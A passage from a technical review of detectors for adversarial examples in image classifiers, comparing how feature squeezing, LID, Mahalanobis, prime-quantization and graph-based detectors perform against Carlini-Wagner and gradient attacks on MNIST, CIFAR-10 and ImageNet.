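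An FPR of 28% is also too high for most uses. If 100 of every 10,000 images are adversarial, the detector on inner layers flags 81 of them along with 2,772 natural images, so about 97% of its alarms are false. The detector's performance is far below the 99% on simple attacks, but closer to the inventors' own results on stronger attacks. Metzen and colleagues report only accuracy, on equal numbers of natural and attacked images, and by that measure an 81% TPR with a 28% FPR comes to 76.5%. Their detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%. They did not test CW. They also counted attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so their figures are not quite comparable with a detection rate on successful examples.

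The cascade does worst because its false alarms accumulate. If the first stage has an FPR of zero, it is safe to add more stages, each of which can catch attacks that the others missed. But if five stages each wrongly rejected 37% of natural images, independently, together they would reject 90%. Carlini and Wagner measured FPRs of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 for the full cascade. These results are not strictly comparable with Li and Li's own, because the dataset changed along with the attack. Li and Li had worked on ImageNet, with examples from the method of Szegedy and colleagues. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives their detection rate on earlier attacks as more than 85%.

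Dropout and blurring did better than most detectors. Both disturb the classifier and rely on an adversarial label changing more easily than a correct one. A CW image at κ = 0 is only just past the boundary, so a small disturbance often moves it back across. Blurring restored the correct label for fewer high-confidence examples, but an attacker still had to triple the distortion to ensure that they stayed misclassified. Feature squeezing, another 2017 detector, exploits the same weakness. The explanation does not fit every result, though. On MNIST, the dropout score caught fewer CW examples than FGSM and JSMA ones, even though an FGSM step usually moves an image well past the boundary.

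### Smaller changes leave less trace

The detectors missed CW examples partly because these differ less from natural images than fast gradient examples do. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong and colleagues trained their detector on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a step of 0.03. It caught 99.97% of new examples at that step and all of those at larger steps, but only 0.3% at a step of 0.01. The detector had learned to recognise changes above a certain size, and it was not generally unreliable, since its FPR was 0.04% throughout.

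A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an FGSM step of 0.03 on each moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.66, and a step of 0.01 moves it about 0.55. This detector had already missed almost all the FGSM images made with the 0.01 step. The average CW distortion in the re-tests was 0.169, about a third of the distance for that step.

The MMD test shows the same pattern on MNIST. Grosse and colleagues measured how far different sets of images lay from the training images:

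| Images compared with the training set | MMD | Batch needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural test images | 0.105 | none |
| FGSM, step 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| FGSM, step 0.07 | 0.281 | not reported |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels changed | 0.14 | 100 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel changed | 0.10 | more than 500 |

"Reliable" here means that all 200 repetitions of the test detected the attack. The decision-tree attack works on a different kind of classifier, but it shows that the test has little to detect when an attack changes only one pixel. The test's signal shrinks as the change gets smaller, so its failure on CW examples would be expected.

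Carlini and Wagner argue that, since MMD is one of the most powerful tests for data with many dimensions, statistical tests in general will not detect adversarial examples without significant changes. This seems too strong, at least for MNIST. Their own PCA analysis found a clear difference between natural digits and CW examples, so the two sets have different distributions. The MMD test, with its particular family of functions and 100 images, did not detect this difference. The result on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss, since they used all 10,000 test images.

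Size cannot be the full explanation either. Metzen and colleagues also tested an L2 version of BIM with limits equivalent to 0.08 to 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. The CW average of 0.169 falls within that range, yet their detector did fairly well whenever the attack was strong enough to fool the classifier on most images. The shape of the change probably matters too. FGSM's equal steps give its changes a regular texture, which CW's uneven L2 changes lack. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector can generalise only if attacks are consistent in which of the many possible changes they produce.

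### Detectors trained on the wrong attack

Detectors that learn from examples often fail on attacks missing from their training data. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network's outlier class on FGSM examples alone, the network flagged only 9.63% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. When they trained it on JSMA examples instead, it flagged 96.6% of FGSM examples at a step of 0.275. Gong and colleagues found that their detector did not generalize in either direction, although training on a mixture brought it above 99% on both attacks.

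Metzen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on ten classes of ImageNet. A detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on new FGSM examples but 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on every attack tested. Detectors generally transferred well from stronger attacks to weaker ones, but much less well in the other direction. A detector trained only on FGSM would therefore probably miss many CW examples.

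The detectors in the re-tests were trained on Carlini-Wagner (CW) examples. This worked on MNIST, where the outlier class caught 98.5% of new CW examples, the network labelled half of the rest correctly, and the binary classifier was 98% accurate. Training on untargeted examples also worked for detecting targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the same two methods caught 70% of CW examples only at a false positive rate of 40%, and the cascade did worse despite similar training. Unfamiliarity with CW examples therefore can't explain the misses on CIFAR-10, though it may explain why a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) misses them.

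Poor training may explain some of the remaining failures. Carlini and Wagner found the detector on inner layers very hard to train. They tried different optimisers, settings and starting weights, and reported the best detector they obtained. The detector's inventors had also struggled to train it. On their ImageNet images, a detector trained on small L2 changes did no better than chance, but one trained on changes three times as large recognised the small ones with 78% accuracy. The small changes evidently contained a signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

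Detection also depends on where the detector connects to the classifier. Metzen and colleagues got their best results on FGSM and BIM from a middle layer, but on DeepFool from a later one. DeepFool is the closest of their attacks to the CW L2 attack, since both try to minimise the L2 change. Carlini and Wagner connected the detector to the output of the first residual block, and a later layer might have worked better. The 81% at an FPR of 28% is therefore better read as the best they could get from someone else's method than as the most it can achieve. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, treats this dependence on the layer as a serious limitation and suggests that a defender would need several detectors for different attacks and settings.

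### Blank borders in MNIST

PCA appeared to work very well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each principal component's weight in natural digits and in CW examples. The weights did not differ for the first components but differed greatly for the later ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found.

MNIST's makers centred each digit on a slightly larger blank square, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. PCA lists the patterns that vary least last, and on MNIST these consist mostly of border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 patterns together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Any change to the border therefore gives these patterns weights far outside the natural range.

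CW examples usually change the border a little. The L2 attack penalises the square of each change, so moving a border pixel by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance. If that pixel has even a slight influence on the target label, the attack will change it. But an attacker could leave the border blank, which would remove the signal with very little effect on the attack. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame, PCA showed no detectable difference between natural images and CW examples.

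As this episode shows, a detector can have a high detection rate for a reason that has little to do with adversarial examples in general. In slides for a talk on the re-tests, Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to separate the artefacts of one attack from the properties that all adversarial examples share. Testing on a second dataset is an easy way to check, and here it would have exposed the problem immediately.

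### Density scores that point the wrong way

The density score detected CW examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. It relies on adversarial images lying in sparse regions, far from the training data for the label they receive. To find out why it failed on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner scored each test image and its closest adversarial version. In 80% of pairs, the adversarial image had the higher score, meaning that it resembled its false class more closely than the original resembled its true one.

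Feinman and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They tracked several MNIST digits through successive steps of BIM and saw the density for the true class fall while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. They expected an attack to move an image towards the training data of the wrong class without quite reaching it. They warned that the density score might fail if the image ended very close to that data, and added the dropout score for such cases. Carlini and Wagner think MNIST simply suits this approach. The density score acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that similar methods resist attacks well on MNIST.

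The 80% figure compares each image with its own original, which a defender never has, so it is not a detection rate. Without the original, flagging high scores instead of low ones would not necessarily work either, because the scores of different natural images may vary by much more than the attack changes any one image's score. But the figure does rule out recognising CW examples on CIFAR-10 by their low density.

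The re-tests do not directly contradict the AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 that Feinman and colleagues reported. Feinman's group combined the two scores in a single detector, while Carlini and Wagner tested them separately. Feinman's group also used the L0 version of the CW attack rather than the L2 version, and included images with random noise among the non-adversarial ones. The dropout score alone caught 95% of CW examples on CIFAR-10, so the combined detector might well have done better in the re-tests than the density score suggests.

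### How far the results carry, and how to report them

The re-tests cover two datasets of very small images, and the results on the two often differ. MNIST in particular may make detection look too easy, because a simple digit needs a much larger change than a colour photograph to become adversarial. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, show a photograph that FGSM could make adversarial with a tiny step, and a digit that needed a step at least 50 times as large. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on more than MNIST and call CIFAR-10 a reasonable choice for the time being. They also point out that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, but this does not show how easy the resulting examples are to detect, and the re-tests include no detection rates on ImageNet.

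The results also don't cover every CW attack. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted L2 version against all ten methods, and in the tests where the attack ignored the detector, they mention high-confidence examples only for blurring. The L0 version changes only a few pixels, so it might leave the border of MNIST images untouched and be easier to detect by other means. The rewritten code also makes the results less certain, especially for the cascade, because Carlini and Wagner do not report reproducing its original result before switching attacks.

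Missing false positive rates (FPRs) make the results harder to compare. Dropout detected 95% of CW examples on CIFAR-10, the best result on that dataset, but without an FPR we can't tell whether the detector would be usable. The missing FPR matters less on MNIST. If Carlini and Wagner kept the threshold at 0.02, the FPR stayed below 1%, because it depends only on the natural images, and the 75% detection rate is fairly good.

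Carlini and Wagner advise reporting the TPR at an FPR of 1%, but they do not do so for their own CW results. Most of the FPRs there are between 28% and 40%, and a TPR measured at such a high FPR is a poor guide to the TPR at 1%. If the scores of natural and adversarial images form two bell curves of equal width, the detector on inner layers would catch roughly 19% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%. The outlier class and the binary classifier would catch about 6%, and the first stage of the cascade about 3%. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so the true rates could be much higher or lower.

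## Tests in which Carlini-Wagner examples are the easier ones to catch

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector that, like blurring and dropout, relies on how easily an adversarial label changes. On colour images it caught nearly all of the paper's CW examples but missed most of the FGSM ones, so CW is not the hardest attack for every detector. However, the result depends heavily on the confidence setting κ, and the CW attack got past the same detector every time when κ was high enough.

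### How feature squeezing works

Feature squeezing classifies an image twice, once as it is and once after simplifying it. A natural image should get much the same probabilities both times. In an adversarial image, the simplification may remove the change that produced the wrong label. With g(x) for the classifier's list of probabilities, the score is the sum of the absolute differences:

score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁

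The score is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 2 if they go from 100% for one class to 100% for another. With two classes, the score is 0.6 if the probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, and 1.6 if they change to 10% and 90%.

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification, which they call squeezers:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour; five bits leave 32, and one bit leaves two.
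- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels but keeps the edges of objects.
- Non-local means replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area, so that random variation cancels out.

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so the detector runs several squeezers and keeps the highest score. The best combination on CIFAR-10 was 5-bit colour, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means. With this combination, the detector flagged images scoring above 1.14, a threshold that at most 5% of natural training images exceeded. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial images, but Xu and colleagues picked the combination that worked best on the attacks they were testing, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

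### Detection rates by attack

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and measured detection on about half of the results, counting only successful adversarial examples. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the CW attacks targeted either the next class in the list or the least likely class according to the classifier. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for these two targets, in that order.

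| Attack | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, caught | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, caught | MNIST, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.863 | 20.8% | 3.009 | 43.4% | 100% |
| BIM | 0.368 | 55.0% | 1.406 | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 77.4% | 0.726 | 78.6% | not tested |
| JSMA | 4.954, 5.488 | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested | not tested | 100%, 100% |
| CW L2 | 0.288, 0.358 | 100%, 100% | 0.666, 1.027 | 91.5%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
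| CW L-infinity | 0.446, 0.527 | 98.1%, 100% | 1.312, 1.909 | 97.9%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| CW L0 | 2.103, 2.530 | 98.1%, 100% | 6.825, 9.082 | 98.2%, 100% | 91.1%, 93.8% |

The false positive rate (FPR) was 4.9% on CIFAR-10, 8.3% on ImageNet and 4.0% on MNIST. The ImageNet result shows that a threshold set for a 5% FPR on one sample of natural images can produce a noticeably higher rate on another. Each detection rate is based on only about 50 images, so the true rate for FGSM, measured at 20.8%, could easily be anywhere from 12% to 34%. Even 34% is far below the CW detection rates.

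The detector flagged only 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10, so counting them would have lowered its detection rate. When Xu and colleagues tightened the threshold to a false positive rate of 1.28%, to match a rival detector called MagNet, the detection rate over all attacks fell from 84.5% to 61.9%.

On MNIST the ranking changes, and the L0 version of CW is the hardest to catch. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white. If FGSM raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, reducing the image to one-bit colour rounds it back to 0. The L0 attack moves a few pixels almost all the way from black to white. Rounding cannot undo these changes, but the median filter removes most of them.

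The classifier also affects the false alarms. Xu, Evans and Qi's short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the 2 by 2 median filter alone. The filter caught 95.3% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 20.3%, and 99.3% on MNIST at 1.7%. Xu, Evans and Qi attribute the high FPR to their CIFAR-10 classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate and gave unstable answers on many natural images. With a 94.8% accurate classifier, the same filter caught at least 97.9% of the L2 CW examples with the threshold set for a 5% FPR. The two experiments also differed in their attack settings and in how the threshold was chosen, so the better classifier may not account for the whole improvement.

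### Why a smaller change is easier to undo

Xu and colleagues suggest in their note that squeezing works so well on CW examples because the attack changes the image as little as possible. The four-pixel model from the explanation of the CW attacks shows how this could happen. The target class trails by 1 in that model, so an attack has to gain at least that much. Suppose a squeezer removes 30% of every change:

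| Attack | Gain before squeezing | Gain after squeezing | Label after squeezing | Share of the change to remove before the label reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2, κ = 0 | 1 | 0.7 | true | almost none |
| CW L2, κ = 1 | 2 | 1.4 | target | 50% |
| FGSM, step 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.89 | target | 63% |

The CW example at κ = 0 returns to its true label, so the two predictions differ and the detector can flag it. The FGSM example keeps its wrong label, and the classifier gives a consistent wrong answer. A CW attacker can get the same protection by raising κ. If the target class trails by G and the squeezer removes a share r of the change, the wrong label survives when

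(1 − r)(G + κ) > G, or equivalently κ > rG/(1 − r)

With r at 30%, κ has to exceed 0.43 if the target class trails by 1 (G = 1) and 1.29 if it trails by 3. A given κ therefore protects an attacker less when the target class trails by more. Real filters don't shrink every change by the same share, so the model explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how far PGD overshoots the decision boundary. On a straight line from a natural CIFAR-10 image to its PGD version, the wrong class's score equalled the correct class's 43% of the way along, on average. A filter would have to undo more than half of the average PGD change to restore the label. For a CW example at κ = 0, the scores are equal almost at the end of the line.

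Distortion size alone does not explain the detection rates, though. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 55% of the BIM examples, whose average L2 distortion was 0.368, and 100% of the CW L2 examples targeting the least likely class, whose average was 0.358. The CW L-infinity examples had larger distortions than BIM's by both the L2 and L-infinity measures, yet the detector still caught nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues say only that they suspect size is the reason. Their BIM attack was untargeted and their CW attacks were all targeted, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of targeting.

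### A noise test that ranks the attacks the other way round

Roth and colleagues also disturb the image, by adding random noise, but their detector measures whether the logits drift in a particular direction, not whether the label changes. If an attack has made the classifier label a dog as a cat, noise tends to undo part of the attack's change, so the logit for "dog" rises relative to the logit for "cat", even if "cat" stays higher. Noise has no such consistent effect on a natural picture of a cat.

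For an image x that the classifier labels y, and any other class z, the test computes how much z gains on y when noise η is added:

g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

where f_z and f_y are the logits. Some pairs of classes drift more than others, so Roth and colleagues subtract the average gain for that pair on natural training images and divide by its standard deviation. They then average over many noisy copies and flag the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class z.

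For example, suppose noise takes "cat" from 10 to 8 and "dog" from 6 to 7. "Dog" has gained 3 on "cat". If its average gain in natural pictures of cats is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised score is (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5, which is very unusual. The label is still "cat", so a detector that only checked for a change of label would miss the example. In Roth and colleagues' tests, the true class typically gained under noise without ever becoming the most likely one. The full method is slow because it draws 256 samples for each type and strength of noise, but Roth and colleagues saw no large drop in performance with a single type and fewer samples.

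| Dataset and classifier | Attack | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD, L-infinity | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD, L-infinity | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | PGD, L-infinity | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, five classifiers | PGD, L-infinity | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD, L2 | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | CW, L2 | 91.6% | 4.8% |

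CW examples are harder to detect here. On the same seven-layer network, the detector missed 8.4% of CW examples and 5.0% of L-infinity PGD examples, and it raised six times as many false alarms with CW. Roth and colleagues call this a slight decrease in performance, which understates it. The rates include the roughly 4% of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, but these are too few to explain the difference in false alarms.

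The reason may be that a PGD example has a large lead for noise to reduce, while a CW example with a low κ has a very small one. Roth and colleagues do not give the κ they used. They note that they calibrated the detector on L-infinity attacks and think L2 attacks would have worked better for CW.

They also compare their results with feature squeezing, which caught all the L2 CW examples but only 55% of BIM examples at an FPR of about 5%. The comparison isn't matched, because their PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, while BIM in the feature-squeezing tests could change it by only about 2/255. But feature squeezing has more trouble catching larger BIM changes, so a matched test would probably widen the contrast.

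*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later work exposed flaws in the noise test by using PGD with a purpose-built objective.

### What a higher confidence setting does

The 2017 re-tests had already shown that κ matters. Blurring undid most low-confidence examples, and Carlini and Wagner had to triple the distortion to make high-confidence ones survive it. In the linear model, tripling would be necessary if the blur removed two-thirds of each change. The resulting distance of about 6.2 is slightly more than FGSM's 5.9 on MNIST in the feature-squeezing tests. An attacker whose examples must survive blurring therefore gives up the very small changes the CW attack is known for.

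Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran the L2 attack at several values of κ against the feature-squeezing detector, with the same classifiers and thresholds as its inventors. They used 100 random images per dataset. The CIFAR-10 results show how often the attack got past the detector, with the average L2 distortion in brackets:

| κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
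|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% (0.274) | 0% (0.368) | 0% (0.445) |
| 30 | 78% (0.712) | 51% (0.901) | 6% (1.006) |
| 50 | 96% (1.416) | 98% (1.954) | 94% (2.129) |
| 70 | 100% (2.827) | 100% (4.713) | 100% (4.962) |

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal. That is reasonable for the untargeted attack at κ = 50, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 6 or 7 brightness levels out of 255, but harder to accept for the targeted attacks at κ = 70, where the equivalent change is about 22 levels.

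Their untargeted results also help to separate size from target. If every CW example fooled the classifier, the detector caught 68% at κ = 10 and 22% at κ = 30. These fit neatly among the untargeted attacks that Xu and colleagues tested:

| Untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 | L2 distortion | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 77.4% |
| CW, κ = 10 | 0.274 | 68% |
| BIM, small limit | 0.368 | 55.0% |
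| CW, κ = 30 | 0.712 | 22% |
| FGSM | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| CW, κ = 50 | 1.416 | 4% |

Detection falls steadily as the distortion grows, whichever attack produced it. The two groups used different images, but the pattern supports the suspicion that distortion size is the main reason, at least among untargeted attacks. It also suggests that using targeted attacks contributed a good deal to the near-perfect results on CW. As the linear model predicts, a κ of 30 protects an untargeted example from detection much better than an example aimed at the least likely class.

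The MNIST results do not match this prediction. No CW example got past the detector at κ = 10, but at κ = 30, 64% of untargeted examples and 91% of those aimed at the least likely class did. Reducing colour to one bit may explain this, since it removes any change that doesn't move a pixel across 0.5, and attacks aimed at distant classes make larger changes to individual pixels.

Detection also depends on which distance the attacker minimises. The elastic-net attack (EAD) is the CW L2 attack with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. On MNIST at κ = 20, Sharma and Chen got 80% of untargeted EAD examples past the detector, compared with 15% of CW examples.

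### Confidence and local intrinsic dimensionality

A higher κ also defeats a detector that never disturbs the image. Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed it in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it quadruples them, and in d dimensions it multiplies them by 2ᵈ. The estimate of d uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an example to its k nearest neighbours:

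LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

The detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality at each layer of the classifier and uses the results to learn to distinguish natural from adversarial examples. Its inventors trained it on CW examples with κ at 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested it with untargeted CW attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They trained a separate detector for each κ, so each had seen examples of the exact attack it faced. They also trained one on a mixture of all five κ values.

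| κ | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, AUC | MNIST, caught | MNIST, AUC | CIFAR-10, caught after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0.991 | 58.6% | 0.892 | 44.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 0.939 | 53.8% | 0.860 | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 0.832 | 36.8% | 0.786 | 42.7% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 0.829 | 31.5% | 0.778 | 43.7% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 0.829 | 48.9% | 0.819 | 41.7% |

Lu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, so these detection rates cannot be compared with those of feature squeezing. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also falls, so the choice of threshold can't be the cause. Unfamiliar examples can't be the cause either, given how they trained the detectors. Mixed training halved the detection rate at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 and didn't improve it much anywhere else. On MNIST, detection partly recovers at κ = 40, so a higher κ does not always help the attacker.

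In another test, Lu and colleagues made CW examples on one network and ran them on a different, defended one. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 1% of them at κ = 0 and 17.7% at κ = 40. The defended classifier labelled 96% of the first group and 84% of the second correctly on its own, so these rates mostly describe failed attacks and are weak evidence of a reversal.

A CW detection rate is therefore incomplete without its κ, which readers cannot always recover. Sharma and Chen write that the feature-squeezing experiments used κ = 10 on both datasets. On MNIST, with the next class as the target, the distortions roughly agree, at 2.87 in the original experiments and 2.75 in Sharma and Chen's. On CIFAR-10, the original examples had smaller distortions, at 0.288 against 0.368. The classifier's average confidence in them was 97.9%, although a lead of 10 logits over nine other classes guarantees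 at least 99.96%. Either Xu and colleagues used a lower κ on CIFAR-10, or rounding the pixels afterwards reduced the examples' lead.

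## Detection rates that authors report for their own methods

The people who design a detector usually publish the first detection rates for it, and often the only ones. They choose the classifier, the attack settings and the threshold, and normally run the rival detectors themselves. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 report nearly perfect detection, but only one gives a detection rate for CW examples alone, and one includes no CW tests.

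### Distances between activations

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Many detectors check whether an image's activations resemble those of natural images. Xingjun Ma and colleagues' 2018 detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), does this using the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours.

LID averages the logarithms of the distance ratios, which loses some detail. Suppose an image has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms of their ratios to the largest distance are −1.39, −0.69 and 0, and the LID estimate is 1.44. Neighbours at distances 1.41, 1.41 and 4 give the same estimate. A 2022 refinement, multiLID, keeps the logarithms separate and trains a classifier on all of them, so it can distinguish the two cases.

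Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed another distance in 2018. Their detector finds the average activations μ_c of the natural training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how activations vary within classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = minimum over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of activations for image x. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for more where natural images vary little. For example, take two independent activations with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that is 3 units from the average on the first scores 9, but an image that is 3 units away on the second scores only 0.09. Like the density score in the 2017 re-tests, this method assumes that attacked images lie far from natural ones with the same label. On CIFAR-10, CW examples often don't.

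### Comparing neighbours in two spaces

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's neighbours among the classifier's activations with its neighbours among slightly altered pixels. An attack has to move the activations towards a wrong class but hardly changes the pixels, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer be related in the usual way.

The detector alters the pixels by rounding them to prime numbers. It multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the decimals, and moves to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With a factor of 100, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is either 0.37 or 0.41.

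Activations and pixels have different dimensions, so the detector can't measure the distance from a point in one space to a point in the other. It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside one set of points with the distances inside another:

GW² = minimum over γ of Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|² γ(x, y) γ(x′, y′)

x and x′ are points in the first set, y and y′ are points in the second, and γ is the amount of each point in one set that is matched with each point in the other. Suppose both sets consist of two equally weighted points, 1 apart in the first set and 3 apart in the second. The best matching is one to one. Two of the four terms are zero, and the other two are |1 − 3|² × ¼ = 1 each, so GW² is 2. If the points were equally far apart in both sets, GW² would be zero.

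The detector calculates this distance for the positions of the neighbours and for their labels, and also measures how much the two sets of labels differ. It takes these three measurements for the 8 nearest neighbours and for 3 cluster centres that represent the whole dataset. The resulting six numbers per image go to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples.

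Kaul and colleagues report a TPR of 96.33% for their detector on CW examples at κ = 0, using CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network. They also tested four older detectors on the same attack, including MetaAdvDet, which learns from small sets of natural and attacked examples, and MagNet, which flags images that a network trained on natural images cannot reproduce well.

The paper's tables of CW results give each detector's TPR and its accuracy on 1,000 natural and 1,000 attacked images. Because the two sets are the same size, accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of natural images let through, so the FPR is 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy. For the new detector, the FPR is 1 + 0.9633 − 2 × 0.9697, or 2.4%. The last column estimates the TPR at an FPR of 1%, assuming that natural and attacked scores form two bell curves of equal width.

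| Detector | CW examples caught | FPR, from the accuracy | Rough TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime quantization | 96.33% | 2.4% | 93% |
| Feature squeezing, one filter | 93.20% | 21.2% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.90% | 12.8% | 17% |
| MetaAdvDet | 56.82% | 54.0% | 1% |
| MagNet | 39.30% | 26.0% | 3% |

The new detector's detection rate was three percentage points higher than that of feature squeezing, which raised almost nine times as many false alarms. Kaul and colleagues had set feature squeezing's threshold to flag 20% of natural training images and the Mahalanobis detector's to flag 15%. At a common FPR, the new detector's lead over feature squeezing would therefore probably be much larger.

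The competing methods may also have scored lower than they could have. Kaul and colleagues ran feature squeezing with only the 2 by 2 median filter. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the same filter caught at least 97.9% of L2 CW examples with the threshold set for a 5% FPR. That is a higher detection rate at a lower FPR than Kaul and colleagues found, and the detection rate is far above the bell-curve estimate. Xu and colleagues used a different network and targeted attacks, which the filter catches more easily, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a competing method's score depends on who tests it.

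The Mahalanobis result is weaker evidence still. On ImageNet, where Kaul and colleagues tested six attacks other than CW, their version of this detector flagged every image, natural or attacked, and its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. It did about as well as guessing on all six attacks, so it may have been badly fitted to the network. The CW comparison also omits the strongest competing method in the paper, a 2023 method labelled EA, which came within one percentage point of the new detector's accuracy on PGD examples from CIFAR-10.

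### Doubts about the prime-quantization result

Some of Kaul and colleagues' other experiments make their main result harder to interpret. When they replaced prime rounding with rounding to evenly spaced values, accuracy on a mixture of gradient attacks fell from 94% to 62%. They conclude that the structure of the secret prime scheme is essential. Yet accuracy hardly changed when they varied the power of ten from 10³ to 10⁸.

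At 10⁸, neighbouring primes are never more than 220 apart, so the rounding moves a pixel by at most about two millionths, while one brightness level in an ordinary image is 0.004. Rounding that fine barely changes the picture, and evenly spaced values of similar fineness should work just as well. It is hard to see how both results can be right unless the evenly spaced version was much coarser.

The detector is also sensitive to settings that its designers tuned. Using 10 nearest neighbours instead of 8 reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%, and using 7 cluster centres instead of 3 reduced it to 83.5%. Kaul and colleagues call the method broadly robust to the number of neighbours, but the 11.7-point drop makes that description too favourable. They chose 8 and 3 because these values gave the best results, so rates on a new dataset will probably be somewhat lower until the detector is tuned again.

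It is also unclear what the detector responds to. It flagged 96.33% of images in which five random pixels had changed, the same rate as for CW examples, and 95.33% of images rotated by 8 degrees. If the test included images that the classifier still labelled correctly, many of these detections would be false alarms in practice. Kaul and colleagues argue from a test with random noise that natural damage to an image does not trigger the detector, but this fits poorly with its response to five random pixels.

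The detector was 96.1% accurate on Carlini-Wagner examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It takes about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.005 seconds for feature squeezing.

### A graph of the network's activity

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records activity throughout the network instead of comparing distances. It turns each classification into a graph. Each node represents a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of the image) and stores the average, size and sparsity of its activations. The links between nodes carry the classifier's weights. The method drops nodes with little activity, so each image produces its own graph. A second neural network then learns to distinguish the graphs of natural images from those of attacked images.

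Ben Hmida and Khan did not test NeuroTrace against CW. Their six attacks on CIFAR-10 included FGSM, PGD and a version of auto-PGD, and could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on the same dataset, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.013 when the target class was chosen at random. NeuroTrace's results are therefore very weak evidence of how well it would detect CW examples.

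Ben Hmida and Khan's results are also useful because they include the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, as Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017. Each row of the table below describes a detector trained and tested on the same attack, with 200 natural and 200 attacked test images.

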